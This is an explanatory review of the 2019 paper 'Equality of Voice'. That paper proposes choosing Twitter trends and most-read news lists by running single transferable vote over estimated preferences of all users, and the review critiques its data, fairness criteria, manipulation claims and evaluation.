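# Equality of Voice: Choosing Trending Topics by Election (Chakraborty, Patro, Ganguly, Gummadi and Loiseau, 2019)

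## The problem: trending lists chosen by a few active users

*Equality of Voice* is a computer science paper about the lists of popular items that websites show to all their visitors, such as Twitter's trending topics or a newspaper's most-read stories. Abhijnan Chakraborty, Gourab K. Patro, Niloy Ganguly, Krishna P. Gummadi and Patrick Loiseau presented it in Atlanta in January 2019 at FAT*, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They treat each list as the result of an election that the website holds repeatedly, and they attribute the bias in the lists to faults in that election. They propose giving every user an equal vote, including users who posted or read nothing. To do this, they estimate each user's preferences and count them with the single transferable vote, a rule best known from Ireland's parliamentary elections.

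The technical name for such a list is a top-K recommendation, meaning K items, often ten, chosen from a pool of thousands. Some top-K lists are personalised, but the paper deals with the non-personalised kind, which shows everyone in a country or region the same items. Websites fill these lists using popularity signals, such as how many people read a story, share it or post a given hashtag (a keyword marked with #). Twitter looked for sudden jumps in use rather than high totals. The distinction between personalised and non-personalised lists was already blurring. In a shareholder letter attached to Twitter's *Form 8-K* (2017), the company reported that over the summer of 2017 it had applied machine learning to "further personalize Trends".

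Trending topics reach people who would never have looked for them, and journalists report them as news, so people try to get topics listed. Chakraborty and colleagues cite a *Politico* investigation that attributed the 2018 trend #ReleaseTheMemo largely to automated accounts. They also discuss Facebook's trending section. Critics accused its human editors of political bias, and after Facebook removed the editors, critics accused the company of listing fake news.

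### Who makes a trend

Chakraborty, Ganguly and Gummadi, with three other researchers, had already studied the people behind Twitter's trends in *Who Makes Trends?* (Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues, 2017). They collected a 1% sample of all tweets from July to September 2016 and recorded every five minutes which topics were trending in the United States. They called a user a promoter of a topic if the user had posted on it before it became a trend, and they compared the promoters' gender, race and age with those of US Twitter users in general.

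Twitter does not publish users' gender, race or age, so the team inferred them from profile pictures with Face++, a commercial face recognition service. They dropped users with a default picture, no recognisable face or several faces, which left about 1.7 million of roughly 4 million US users. To check the labels, they asked three volunteers to label 100 pictures and took the majority view as correct. Face++ matched the majority on gender in 88% of cases, on race in 79% and on age group in 68%. The volunteers often disagreed with each other about age.

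The comparison covered 1,430 trending hashtags, each with at least 100 promoters of known demographics. Promoters differed significantly from the Twitter population in gender for 61.23% of these trends, in race for 80.19%, and in gender, race and age taken together for 88.25%. The statistical test used (Fisher's exact test, at the 5% level) detects a difference but doesn't measure its size, so even a small skew can be significant when a trend has enough promoters. Men were overrepresented among promoters in 53.25% of trends and underrepresented in the rest.

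The team counted a group as under-represented in a trend if its share of the trend's promoters was below 80% of its share of users, a threshold they took from US employment discrimination practice. Women were under-represented more often than men, and black and Asian users more often than white users. Middle-aged black women were the most under-represented group.

That last result depends on Face++, the most questionable part of the method. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess gender from faces and found that they failed most often on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Face++ was one of the three, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Still, the 2017 team used the same software on the promoters and on the comparison population,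 so if Face++ mislabelled many black women as men, it undercounted them in both groups and much of the error should cancel. The finding is probably right in direction, but its exact size is uncertain.

The 2017 study also found that the people who took up a topic after it reached the trending list were more like Twitter's users as a whole than the people who had promoted it. A narrow group chose the topic and a wider public then adopted it, which is a reason to care about who chooses.

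### The list as an election

*Who Makes Trends?* described a skew in the input but did not propose a different way to build the list. Chakraborty and colleagues arrive at one by treating the list as the result of an election. The items that people post or read during some interval are the candidates, each post or read is a vote, the recommendation algorithm is the voting rule, and the ten items on the list are the winners. The site holds a new election after each interval, which can be any length, such as five minutes, an hour or a day. Since the list has several places, this is a multi-winner election, like the election of a council.

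Describing the choice of trending topics as an election turns the vague complaint that "the trends are biased" into specific questions long asked about elections: who votes, how often, among how many candidates, and how much support a winner needs. It also makes the theory of voting rules applicable, and *Equality of Voice* later draws its fairness criteria from that theory.

The analogy with an election is loose in places. Someone who posts a hashtag to denounce it still counts as voting for it. Also, a rule that rewards sudden jumps compares a topic with its own past, while an election compares candidates with one another. "Equality of Voice" treats Twitter's actual rule, which the researchers did not know, as a black box.

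Chakraborty and colleagues studied the election in two datasets. For Twitter, they gathered what they describe as a 1% sample of all tweets posted in the United States from February to July 2017, more than 230 million tweets by around 15 million users. During July they also collected Twitter's US trends every 15 minutes. Of the 10,877 trending topics they found, they kept the 4,367 that were hashtags. The news dataset, Adressa, comes from *Adresseavisen*, a local newspaper in Trondheim, Norway, which released it for research with the university NTNU. The version they used records which of 48,486 stories each of about 3.1 million anonymised users read between January and March 2017, and for how long. Adressa contains no trending list, so they simulated a daily list of the ten most-read stories.

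### Four faults

The main problem the paper addresses is that hardly anyone votes. In an average cycle, only 0.052% of the 15 million Twitter users in the data, or about 7,800 people, used any hashtag. On an average day, 4.54% of the Adressa users read any news. Everyone else is a silent user for that cycle, with no influence on the list. Silent users include both people who were on the site but posted nothing and people who were asleep or at work and would not have seen the list either. It is easier to justify giving the first group a voice than the second.

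Those who do vote can vote many times. Only 35% of participating Twitter users voted once in a cycle, using a single hashtag. The others used several hashtags or repeated the same one. Reading habits on Adressa varied just as widely. "Equality of Voice" could not determine whether Twitter counted more than one post per user when choosing trends, so it says only that the system may be vulnerable.

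There are also too many candidates for anyone to look through. At least 3,000 hashtags compete in an average Twitter cycle, and around 2,000 stories compete in a day on Adressa. A Twitter user mostly sees what the accounts nearby are posting, and picks from that. The bigger difficulty is vote splitting. People with ordinary interests scatter their votes over dozens of similar topics, sometimes over several hashtags for the same event, while a small group with one cause puts all its votes on one topic.

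Low turnout and split votes let a topic trend with almost no support. Most of the Twitter trends in the data had the backing of less than 0.001% of users, or fewer than 150 people out of 15 million. At that level of support, a campaign with a few hundred accounts, real or automated, could make a topic of its choice trend across the whole country.

### How far to trust the Twitter shares

The shares of 0.052% and 0.001% need a correction that Chakraborty and colleagues do not make. This is an interpretation of their method, not one of their findings.

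*Equality of Voice* counted voters in a sample of tweets. If the sample holds 1% of tweets, a person who posts one hashtagged tweet in a 15-minute cycle has a 1% chance of being counted as a voter and is otherwise recorded as silent. *Variation across Scales* (Wu, Rizoiu and Xie, 2020) measured the same kind of loss in a far denser sample, which held about 53% of the tweets on a set of keywords but missed 26% of the users who had posted them. A 1% sample must miss a much larger share. The number of people who voted in an average cycle could therefore be as high as 780,000, a hundred times the 7,800 counted.

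The electorate of 15 million is also too small, because it includes only people with at least one tweet in the sample over six months. Twitter reported 68 million monthly users in the United States for the second quarter of 2017 and 69 million for the third. With 780,000 voters among 68 million users, turnout is a little over 1%, about twenty times the published figure. Scaling up the 150 supporters of a trend in the same way gives up to 15,000, or about 0.02% of users. Both results are upper limits, because people who post several times in a cycle are more likely to appear in the sample, so the multiplier for them is smaller.

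The problem remains after the correction, since even on the most generous count about 99 in 100 users are silent in any given cycle. But the correction weakens the claim about manipulation, because an attacker who needs thousands of accounts has a harder task than one who needs 150.

Independent evidence also points to a quiet majority. For Pew Research Center's *Sizing Up Twitter Users*, researchers surveyed 2,791 American adults on Twitter and linked their answers to their accounts. The median user tweeted twice a month, and the most active tenth wrote 80% of the tweets. These numbers expose a further gap in the 2017 data. Someone who tweets twice a month writes twelve tweets in half a year, and a 1% sample has only about an 11% chance of catching any of them. A typical member of the most active tenth, at 138 tweets a month, is almost certain to appear. The 15 million "voters" are thus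 mostly people who post a good deal, and the quietest users, on whose behalf the paper argues, are largely missing from its electorate. (Pew also found that 65% of the most active tenth were women, so the shortage of women among trend promoters can hardly come from women tweeting less.)

The other two Twitter figures probably err in the opposite direction. A thin sample misses rare hashtags, so more than 3,000 candidates must have been competing. It also affects the 35% by hiding repetition, since a user who posts the same hashtag in ten tweets will usually appear with only one of them. But the sample is more likely to include heavy posters than light ones, which pushes the 35% the other way, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

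All this assumes that the data came from a 1% sample of all tweets, which is not certain. Twitter offered two free streams at the time. One delivered roughly 1% of all public tweets, which researchers could sort by country only afterwards. The other let researchers filter by location in advance. Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues (2013) explain in *Is the Sample Good Enough?* that this second stream dropped tweets only when the matching ones exceeded 1% of all tweets. Chakraborty and colleagues mention both a 1% sample and location filters. If they used the filtered stream, they may have collected nearly every tweet with a location tag but none of the many without one. There would then be no basis for multiplying by a hundred, though most tweets by US users would still be missing. The choice of stream also affects which users appear in the data. Alizadeh, Zare and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing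 Methods for Creating a National Random Sample of Twitter Users*, found that users from the 1% stream had different characteristics from those found through location searches.

Morstatter and colleagues found that the filtered stream often gave the wrong ten most used hashtags, while random samples of the same size gave the right ones. Any top-ten list computed from the sample in "Equality of Voice" could be wrong for the same reason.

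The Adressa figures do not depend on a sample of tweets, but their reader count seems too high. Norway had a little over 5 million inhabitants in 2017, and 3.1 million readers in three months is a lot for a local newspaper. Many of the anonymised users are probably browsers or devices, so a reader with a phone and a laptop would count twice. A visitor who followed a single link in January also counts as a silent voter until the end of March. Turnout among the newspaper's regular readers was surely well above 4.54%.

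## The fairness criteria and the voting rule

If a trending list is the result of an election, it can be judged by the standards of social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. Chakraborty and colleagues use equality of voice, proportional representation and anti-plurality as their criteria. They choose the single transferable vote (STV) because they think it delivers the last two and resists manipulation. STV does deliver proportional representation, but it does not guarantee anti-plurality, and for some sets of ballots no voting rule could deliver both. Their claim about manipulation is partly right, though not for the reasons they give.

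### Three requirements

Equality of voice means one person, one vote. Chakraborty and colleagues want one ballot from every user, including those who post nothing, that ranks all the candidate items by preference. They equate this with the anonymity criterion of social choice theory, but anonymity requires only that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. A site could meet that criterion while ignoring everyone who posted nothing. Including these silent users is an additional requirement, and to meet it the site must fill in ballots for them.

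For proportional representation, "Equality of Voice" uses proportionality for solid coalitions, a criterion that goes back to the philosopher Michael Dummett. A solid coalition is a group of voters who all rank every item in some set above every item outside it, though they may disagree about the order within the set. With n voters and K places on the list, a solid coalition of at least q·n/(K+1) voters must get at least q items from its set. On a list of ten, a coalition of one eleventh of the users (9.1%) can claim one item, and a coalition of two elevenths can claim two. The definition needs two small corrections. The coalition should need more than q·n/(K+1) voters, since otherwise two halves of an electorate could both claim a single place, and its claim should be limited to the number of items in its set.

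The fairness criteria protect groups of users who share a taste. The ballots record only rankings, not gender, race or age. Middle-aged black women, the group most under-represented among trend promoters in the 2017 study, therefore get no guarantee as a group. They benefit only if they share a taste and the people with that taste, including those outside the group, make up an eleventh of the users.

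The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds when there are thousands of candidates, because a user who ranks a single outside hashtag too high drops out of the coalition. Dong and Peters (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, report a similar objection to criteria for elections in which voters approve or disapprove each candidate, which is that real groups seldom agree enough to qualify, so the criteria often require very little. Agreement should be even rarer when users rank all 3,000 hashtags.

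Anti-plurality extends the majority loser criterion for single-winner elections, under which a candidate must lose if a majority of voters rank that candidate last. In the version for lists, an item may not appear if a majority of users rank it in their bottom x percent. Chakraborty and colleagues do not specify a value for x.

### How STV counts the ballots

STV starts from the Droop quota, which is n/(K+1) rounded down, plus one. This is the smallest number of votes that no more than K items can reach at the same time. With 100 voters and two places, the quota is 34, since three items with 34 votes each would need 102 voters.

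Each ballot first counts for its top item. If an item reaches the quota, STV elects it, uses up a quota of its votes and transfers the surplus to those voters' next choices. If no item reaches the quota, STV eliminates the one with the fewest votes and transfers all its ballots to their next choices. This repeats until the list is full. A solid coalition's votes stay inside its set while any item in it remains, and they build up on the remaining items as others are eliminated. Each item the coalition elects uses up one quota of its votes, so a coalition with q quotas of votes elects q items.

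Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate the count with 100 voters, five items and two places. Items 1 and 2 belong to one category, and items 3 and 4 to another. Item 5 represents an extreme opinion and is the first choice of 22 voters and the last choice of the other 78. If the site counts only first choices, items 1 and 5 win, because the 39 voters who favour the second category split almost evenly between items 3 and 4.

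STV counts the votes differently. The example gives only the number of voters who put each item at each rank, so the transfers here are based on the assumptions that all of item 2's supporters rank item 1 second and that item 1's surplus goes to item 4.

| Item | First choices | After STV eliminates item 2 | After it elects item 1 | After it eliminates item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 39 | elected | elected |
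| 2 | 9 | out | out | out |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 | out |
| 4 | 19 | 19 | 24 | 44, elected |
| 5 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Whether item 4 beats item 3 depends on where the five surplus votes go, but item 5 loses in every case. If item 3 gets three or more of them, STV eliminates item 4 and elects item 3 with 44 votes. If item 3 gets none or one, item 4 wins with 44. If it gets two, all three remaining items tie on 22. The tie-break then removes either item 5 or one of items 3 and 4, in which case the other of those two wins with 44. Item 5 never rises above 22 because everyone except its own supporters ranks it last.

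### When the requirements conflict

Item 5 lost because too few voters ranked it first to meet the quota. If 12 more had done so, STV would have elected it despite the objections of the other 66. Chakraborty and colleagues allow for this when they claim that STV satisfies anti-plurality, by exempting items preferred by at least 1/(K+1) of users, but their definition of anti-plurality has no such exemption.

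Switching to another voting rule would not help, because proportionality and anti-plurality can conflict. With 100 voters and a list of ten, the quota is 10. If 10 voters rank an item first and the other 90 rank it last, the 10 are a solid coalition for a set of one, so proportionality requires the item to be on the list. But anti-plurality excludes it because most voters rank it last. This conflict can arise on any list with two or more places. It arises more easily on longer lists, because the share of voters needed to secure a place falls from a third with two places to an eleventh with ten.

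STV does not meet even the weakened criterion, if "preferred" means ranked first. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, construct elections in which STV elects an item although all but two voters prefer a particular unelected one. With four items and one place, the construction has nine voters:

- 2 voters rank A, B, C, D
- 1 voter ranks B, A, C, D
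- 2 voters rank C, B, A, D
- 4 voters rank D, C, B, A

The quota is five. B has the fewest first choices, so STV eliminates it and transfers its one vote to A, which now has three. STV eliminates C next, with two votes. Both of its voters rank B second, but B is already eliminated, so their votes go to A, which wins with five. Yet seven of the nine voters prefer B to A. STV also eliminated C, which would have beaten each of the other items in a head-to-head vote.

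The construction works for any number of items, as long as the number of voters grows too. With 20 items and 524,289 voters, about three quarters of voters place the winner in the bottom tenth of their ballots, and only two rank it first. This violates anti-plurality at x = 10, and the exemption does not cover it. These ballots are contrived, and real rankings may never look like them, so STV may still keep most disliked items off the list in practice.

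### Guaranteeing liked items or limiting disliked ones

Aziz and colleagues also prove that STV satisfies a stronger form of proportionality. A group that prefers every item in one set to every item in another keeps its claim even if some third items are scattered anywhere in its members' rankings. For a list of ten, each stray item raises the number of voters the group needs by one eleventh of the electorate. Two rival proportional rules, the expanding approvals rule and the solid coalition refinement rule, do not satisfy this stronger form. The gain for Twitter is small because, even if every user belonged to the group, it could have at most nine stray items out of thousands and still keep its claim.

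STV can do well on proportionality and still elect an item that nearly everyone would swap for another, because proportionality concerns only whether groups get items they like. Aziz and colleagues distinguish this from whether groups avoid items they dislike. Guests at a buffet can ignore dishes they dislike, so it is enough to guarantee each of them some they like. If a university department adopts ten binding guidelines, everyone must obey all ten, so it matters more that no group is stuck with many it objects to. They treat shared playlists like such guidelines. For these cases they propose a proportional veto, which lets groups exclude items in proportion to their size. One way to provide it is to reverse all the ballots, use STV to choose the items to leave out, and list the rest.

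A trending list is mostly like a buffet, since users can skip topics. Dong and Peters give the home page of a civic participation platform, which is similar to a trending list, as a place to represent users' views proportionally. But showing a hateful hashtag to a whole country does harm that skipping it doesn't undo, so in that case the list is more like a set of binding guidelines.

Still, a proportional veto would be a poor remedy. Under Aziz and colleagues' definition, any group of more than n/(m−K+1) voters can exclude an item that they all rank last, where m is the number of candidates. With 15 million users, 3,000 hashtags and ten places, that is about 5,000 users, so a campaign of that size could keep any topic it chose off the list. Anti-plurality at least requires a majority to exclude a topic, but every ranking has a bottom, even if the user dislikes nothing. Anti-plurality would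 therefore exclude a topic that matters greatly to a tenth of the users and bores everyone else, which is the kind of topic that proportionality protects. Proportionality seems the better principle for choosing the list, with a separate policy for hateful content, since a low ranking can mean either hatred or boredom.

### Can voters manipulate STV?

Chakraborty and colleagues call STV resistant to strategic voting, and they claim in a footnote that it is strategyproof when the rankings are complete, meaning that no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that STV is not strategyproof, whether or not the rankings are complete. As Carrasco, McLennan and colleagues (2025) state the theorem in *The Strategy of Single Transferable Vote*, if there are at least three candidates, any of them can win and chance plays no part, then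 the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins.

Equality of Voice illustrates manipulation with an example of 100 voters. Of these, 40 rank c first, 30 rank a, b, c in that order, and 30 rank b first, half of them with a second and half with c second. Items a and b are tied for elimination. If b is eliminated, c beats a by 55 to 45. If a is eliminated, b beats c by 60 to 40. A voter who prefers a, then b, then c therefore has reason to rank b first, which eliminates a but prevents c from winning.

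That example has only one place to fill. For elections that fill several places, Ordeshook and Zeng found in *Some Properties of Hare Voting with Strategic Voters* that STV is "not necessarily incentive compatible", meaning that a voter may do better by not voting honestly.

The footnote cites a 1991 theorem by John Bartholdi and James Orlin, who proved that deciding whether some ballot would elect a favoured candidate under STV is NP-complete, even for a single seat. No known method solves every case of such a problem quickly when there are many candidates. The theorem concerns the hardest cases and does not establish how hard ordinary ones are.

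Walsh (2010), in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, tested ordinary cases. He generated single-seat elections with up to 128 candidates from random votes, correlated votes, scientists' rankings of spacecraft trajectories for NASA and the votes of a university hiring committee. In almost all of them, a computer could easily find a successful manipulation by one voter or prove that there was none. In the random elections, computing time grew by a factor of about 1.008 for each added candidate, compared with 1.62 in the theoretical bound for an earlier method. In large elections, manipulation was rarely possible because a single voter could hardly ever change the result.

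Groups have more power than individual voters. In random elections with n voters, Walsh found that a coalition of about √n members casting identical ballots could elect a randomly chosen candidate half the time. For 15 million voters, √n is about 3,900. That number is only suggestive, because random votes leave the candidates nearly tied, which is unusual in real elections.

Later work compares STV favourably with other rules, again for a single place. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (Durand, 2025) found that in about 96% of elections built from Netflix ratings and from ballots collected by FairVote, an electoral reform group, no coalition of any size could gain by voting insincerely. It also proved that if even a small fixed share of voters have the same ranking and the rest vote at random, the chance of a successful manipulation falls towards zero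 as the electorate grows. STV does badly with many candidates when all preferences are random. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau, 2026) calculated that in large electorates of this kind, a coalition could manipulate 17% of elections with three candidates and 96% with fourteen. It describes random preferences as unrealistic and close to a worst case. None of these studies covers an election with ten places and thousands of candidates, as a trending list would need.

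STV also violates monotonicity, which means that extra support can make a candidate lose. A topic could therefore drop off the trending list because more users had come to like it. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) gives this violation as a reason for considering other rules. A small change to the example of Carrasco and colleagues shows how it happens. Suppose a has 31 first choices and b has 29, with one fewer voter ranking b, c, a. STV eliminates b, and c wins by 54 to 46. If four of a's supporters instead move c to the top of their ballots, a falls to 27 and is eliminated, its remaining votes pass to b, and c loses by 44 to 56.

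### How many accounts an attacker would need

More practically, Chakraborty and colleagues argue that an attacker would need at least n/(K+1) accounts to make a topic trend. With their n = 15 million users and K = 10 places, the quota is 1,363,637. Most actual trends in their data had fewer than 150 supporters, so the number of accounts needed appears to rise about 9,000-fold.

Some of this increase comes from the thin sample of tweets. With 68 million users, the quota is about 6.2 million, while the 150 supporters in the sample could represent as many as 15,000, so the increase is closer to four hundredfold. Most of the increase comes from giving silent users a ballot, which would have this effect under any voting rule. If only the 7,800 people who posted a hashtag in an average cycle had ballots, STV's quota would be 710.

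A quota of accounts guarantees a topic a place, but fewer may be enough because votes transferred from real users also count. In the nine-voter election, A reached its quota of five with two first choices and three transfers. An attacker promoting a harmless-looking advertising hashtag, which many people rank in the middle, might need far fewer accounts than the quota. A topic that most real users rank last can expect few transfers, so an attacker promoting it would need closer to a full quota. Creating new accounts also enlarges the electorate and therefore the quota, so the number needed without transfers rises to about 1.5 million.

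The NP-completeness theorem and the count of accounts both assume that a manipulator fills in ballots directly. Here the site estimates rankings from what users do, so an attacker could also try to distort the estimates for real users, which neither argument covers.

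## Estimating silent users' preferences and testing the method

STV counts rankings, but Twitter users do not rank hashtags. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore estimate how each user would rank all the candidates.

*Equality of Voice* concedes that a site could run STV on partial rankings, but prefers complete ones to deter strategic voting. This is a weak reason, because Narodytska and Walsh (2014) prove in *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* that, with one seat to fill, any result a group can force under STV with partial ballots it can also force with complete ones. They also report that in Dublin North in 1992 only 8.3% of 43,941 voters ranked all 12 candidates, and the median voter ranked four. The better reason for estimating preferences is that silent users have no ballot. Even users who post name only a few tags, so most of their ballots would run out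 after a transfer or two, and STV would differ little from counting first choices.

### News readers: ratings from reading time

For the Adressa readers, Chakraborty and colleagues estimate preferences from how long each person spent on each story. They divide that time by the average time all readers spent on the story, so that long articles gain no advantage. They then sort each reader's results into fifths and convert them to ratings, from 5 for the top fifth to 1 for the bottom fifth. A story that a reader opens and leaves at once gets a low rating, so a click alone doesn't count as approval.

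This produces a large table of readers and stories that is mostly empty. Equality of Voice fills the gaps using non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes every reader and every story by a short list of numbers, none below zero. To predict a rating, NMF multiplies each of the reader's numbers by the story's matching number and adds the products. If a reader has the numbers 2 and 0.5 and a story has 1.5 and 1, the prediction is 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. An algorithm adjusts the numbers until the predictions are close to the known ratings, with a penalty on large numbers to limit overfitting. Each reader's ballot then ranks the stories by rating, using actual ratings where they exist and breaking ties at random.

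NMF's typical error (root mean square) was 0.87 rating points, against 0.97 for singular value decomposition (SVD). If the five ratings are equally common, guessing 3 every time would give an error of 1.41, so NMF learned something about readers' tastes. But Chakraborty and colleagues do not report whether they measured the error on ratings withheld from the algorithm. The known ratings also cover only stories that people chose to open, while a ballot consists mostly of stories they did not open.

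### Twitter users: interests from the experts they follow

Neither of the usual ways to predict preferences worked on Twitter. One compares a user's tweets with the tweets containing a hashtag, but most users had posted too little for this. The other uses likes and retweets, but it had little to learn from because only 21% of the tweets in the data had received any, and the hashtags kept changing.

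The team instead used data on whom people follow. Twitter users can sort accounts into named lists, such as "economists", and a group that included Ganguly and Gummadi had previously used these names to identify thousands of experts on narrow topics. Someone who follows several experts on a topic is probably interested in it, and a hashtag that several of those experts use probably belongs to that topic.

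Chakraborty and colleagues combine these clues in the formula A = U × T × Hᵀ. Each row of U holds one user's interests across the topics, scaled to add up to 1. T holds the similarity of each pair of topics, which is the number of experts the two topics share divided by the number in at least one of them. Each row of H holds one hashtag's topic weights. A topic's weight is higher when more of its experts use the hashtag and lower when the topic is common to many hashtags. The raised T means H's rows become columns so that the matrices can be multiplied. A holds a score for each combination of user and hashtag.

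Take an invented example with the topics football and politics. There are 50 football experts and 60 politics experts, and 10 people are in both groups, so the similarity of the two topics is 10/100 = 0.1. A user's interests are 0.8 football and 0.2 politics. Multiplying by T gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82 for football and 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28 for politics. Suppose the tag #CupFinal has weights of 0.9 for football and 0.1 for politics, and #BudgetDay has 0.2 and 0.8. Then:

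- #CupFinal scores 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.766
- #BudgetDay scores 0.82 × 0.2 + 0.28 × 0.8 = 0.388

#CupFinal ranks first on the ballot if the user is silent. If the user posts #BudgetDay during the cycle, that tag moves to the top and #CupFinal drops to second. If the user posts several tags, they go at the top in order of use.

The formula measures interest in a subject, not agreement with a message. Two people who follow the same political experts get the same ballot even if one loves a slogan and the other hates it. A tag that no recognised expert uses has no topic weights, so it scores zero for everyone and ranks near the bottom of every ballot except those of the people who posted it. This helps when the tag is spam, but it would also give a low rank to the tag of a new cause that the experts had not yet noticed.

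An attacker could also distort the estimates, because they rely on experts. A campaign might create lists that make a few of its own accounts look like experts, then have those accounts use the tag it is promoting.

### How accurate are the Twitter ballots?

To check the Twitter estimates, the team asked ten volunteers, all active Twitter users, to rank ten hashtags during 15 election cycles. They compared the volunteers' rankings with the estimated ones using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ was 0.702, which means that the two rankings agreed, on average, on the order of about 38 of the 45 pairs of hashtags.

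Chakraborty and colleagues compare the 0.702 with 0.317 for random ordering and conclude that the method works reasonably well. But random orderings should average about zero, because a random order gets about half the pairs right. If each volunteer ranked ten tags in every cycle, there were 150 rankings, and their average would almost never fall more than 0.06 from zero by chance. Ignoring the minus signs would raise the average only to about 0.2. "Equality of Voice" does not explain the 0.317, and whatever raised it may also have raised the 0.702.

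The volunteers were also active users, so the check didn't test the method on the silent users it was designed for. Ordering ten tags may also be much easier than ordering 1,000, especially if the ten cover obviously different subjects.

Inaccurate individual ballots can still produce a good collective result if their errors cancel out. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) had language models fill in ballots from survey answers about real voters. In a vote on city projects in Aarau, Switzerland, the models' ballots agreed with the voters' own only 5.68% of the time, measured by comparing pairs of options. The lists of winning projects agreed 69.9% on average under two proportional rules, neither of which was STV.

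In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues prove that the Borda count, which gives points for every position on a ballot, is robust to errors in predicted preferences, but that a large family of rules based on head-to-head majorities is not. STV belongs to neither group, so its robustness remains an open question. The expert method makes errors less likely to cancel out, because a mistake about a hashtag's topic affects many users' ballots in the same direction.

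### The test

For the Twitter test, Chakraborty and colleagues held an election for each 15-minute cycle in July 2017, nearly 3,000 in all. The candidates were the 1,000 hashtags whose use had risen most since the previous cycle. Twitter's limits on data collection kept them from estimating ballots for all 15 million users, so they used a random sample of 2%, or 300,000 people, which they compare to the random selection of voters in ancient Athens. A sample that size would be enough to measure a tag's share of first choices to within a fraction of a percentage point. For Adressa, they held daily elections in February and March 2017 among the 1,000 stories that the most users had clicked on, with ballots for all users.

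They compared five ways to choose the list:

- Weighted voting (WV) counts every post or read, however many come from one person.
- Plurality voting (PLV) gives each active user one vote, for the item that user posted or read most.
- TT is Twitter's actual list of trending hashtags.
- PLV* counts the first choices on all the estimated ballots.
- STV* runs STV on the same ballots.

Active users still have a large say under PLV* and STV* because their posts determine which 1,000 hashtags can compete, but they have little effect on which of those hashtags win. At the average turnout of 0.052%, only about 156 of the 300,000 sampled users would have posted a hashtag in a given cycle, while the quota for ten places is 27,273. The winners therefore depend almost entirely on the estimated preferences of silent users. Once a hashtag is on the shortlist, a further surge of posts does little for it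 unless the posts come from experts, so the final list reflects people's long-term interests more than what is trending.

### What the test found

The main scores measure satisfaction and dislike. A user counts as satisfied if the list includes at least one of the top ten items on their ballot, and as disliking any item in the bottom tenth of it. The dislike score is the share of users who dislike a chosen item, averaged over all the chosen items.

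| Method | Satisfied users, Twitter | Dislike score, Twitter | Dislike score, Adressa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WV | under 50% | 25% | 25% |
| PLV | under 50% | about 5% | no figure in the text |
| TT | under 50% | about 5% | not applicable |
| PLV* | over 70% | almost zero | no figure in the text |
| STV* | over 70% | almost zero | under 5%, the lowest |

The satisfaction results for Adressa were similar. On Twitter, WV or PLV also selected some spam and hate tags, including one calling for the extermination of Syrians, that were in the bottom tenth of the preference rankings for more than 90% of users. PLV* and STV* selected none of these tags.

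Ten tags drawn at random from 1,000 would satisfy about 10% of users, so even the weaker methods did much better than chance. Random tags would have a dislike score of 10%, so WV's 25% is worse than random. On Twitter, this could be because heavy posters push tags that experts ignore, and the formula then ranks those tags low for everyone else. The result is harder to explain for Adressa, where WV picks the most-read stories. The estimated ballots put these stories in the bottom tenth for a quarter of readers, which casts some doubt on the estimates.

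The score for Twitter's own list (TT) may be too low because the study kept only hashtags, which made up about 40% of the trending topics collected. If TT was a list of ten topics with the phrases removed, it held about four hashtags on average, and a shorter list is less likely to include something a user likes.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the demographic bias of the selected tags, as the distance between the make-up of a tag's users and that of Twitter's US population. STV* chose the least biased tags on gender, race and age, and WV the most biased. Under most methods, women were under-represented among the users of over 40% of the tags, and men among the users of about 15%. Under STV*, these two percentages were almost equal. STV* also considerably reduced the under-representation of black and Asian users, though differences between racial groups remained.

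The chart of average bias in *Equality of Voice* makes the improvement look larger than it is, because its vertical axis runs only from 0.10 to 0.22. For gender, if the measure uses the shares of men and women, those limits correspond to gaps of about 7 and 16 percentage points between a tag's users and the population. The best and worst methods therefore differ by at most about 9 points on average.

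STV* does not use anyone's gender, race or age, but "Equality of Voice" offers an explanation for why it selects less biased tags. For each characteristic, the 100 most biased tags ranked low on most ballots, while the 100 least biased tended to rank higher, so a method that counts everyone's ballot passes over tags with a narrow following. This is plausible, but small numbers could produce some of the same pattern, because a tag with ten users is much more likely to look skewed by chance than one with a thousand. The 2017 study of trend promoters required at least 100 people of known demographics per hashtag, but "Equality of Voice" does not mention a minimum for this comparison.

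### Scoring a list on the ballots that chose it

A more serious weakness is that the satisfaction and dislike scores are calculated from the same estimated ballots that PLV* and STV* use to choose the winners. WV, PLV and TT choose their lists without those ballots but are still scored against them. PLV* and STV* could therefore score well even if the estimates were badly wrong.

Peska and Malecek, in *Coupled or Decoupled Evaluation for Group Recommendation Methods?*, show how much this can matter. They tested eight methods that combine several people's predicted tastes into one list, and scored each list against both the predictions and held-back real ratings or listening records. For groups of eight people with similar taste in films, the two sets of average scores were negatively correlated, at about −0.3. The methods that scored best on predictions were often not the best on real behaviour.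 For dissimilar groups, the two sets of scores mostly matched better, but the best method still differed between them. Held-back data are also biased towards popular items, which people have had more chances to try.

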